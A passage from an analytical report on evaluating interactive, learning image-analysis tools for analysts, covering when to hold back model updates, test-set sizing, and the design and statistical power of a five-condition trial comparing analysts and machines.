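**Holding back updates.** The organisation can keep the old model in use until the new one does at least as well on a trusted set of labelled images, and return to an earlier version if problems appear. The test set has to be fairly large, because with 200 images and 90% accuracy, chance alone gives the score a standard error of about two percentage points, and a slow decline could pass unnoticed. It also has to be current, because a model that had correctly learned Johnson Lake's new shoreline might fail a test made from pictures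 of the full lake.

Holding back every update would also end the quick learning that makes these tools attractive. A reasonable compromise is to update the analyst's own copy of the model immediately and hold back only updates to the shared model. Her mistakes would then affect her own work for a day or so, but other analysts' models would get only labels that had passed a check.

### What a fair trial would compare

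The US Air Force's 2025 planning contest, which Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) describes, compared people with a machine, but it didn't show what the two could do together, or whether the machine would improve by learning from them. A trial of an interactive tool needs five conditions:

| Condition | What it helps to establish |
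|---|---|
| Analyst alone | How good the present work is |
| Machine alone | Whether the analyst improves on the machine |
| Analyst with a fixed model | What the machine's guesses contribute |
| Analyst with a learning model | What learning from her corrections adds |
| Analyst with a learning model and cognitive feedback | What adapting to her workload adds |

The fixed and learning models should start out identical and use the same screen, because otherwise a better interface could look like a benefit of learning. For the last condition, the three-way workload button is a sensible first choice because it is easy to add. A yoked group, whose batch sizes copy those of other analysts, would show whether the timing of the changes mattered.

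Serving analysts should do the work over several weeks, with a change in the images partway through, such as a new season or region. A 30-trial session is too short for the model to learn much or for the analyst to become complacent. Specialists who haven't seen the model's guesses should establish the correct answers, which probably didn't happen in the radar ship study.

Missed objects and false alarms should be scored separately, because a tool can reduce one by increasing the other. Time should include waiting, corrections and any sensor setup. A short rating after each session would be enough to measure workload. Since the researchers know the right answers, they can also count the false labels in each session and check whether analysts catch a smaller share of the model's errors as it improves.

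Measuring "machine alone" performance requires two tests, one of the starting model and one of each trained model, frozen after the last session and run on new images. The researchers should also train a copy on the same images with perfect labels. The performance gap between that copy and the analyst's model would measure how much her missed errors harmed the model.

Finding enough analysts would be the main difficulty. A trial with separate groups would need about 63 people in each of the four conditions with an analyst, or roughly 250 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If each analyst works in all four conditions and scores correlate at about 0.7 between conditions, about 20 people could be enough. The researchers would have to vary the order of the conditions, use a different region each time and reset the model between conditions, but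 analysts would still keep what they had learned in earlier ones.
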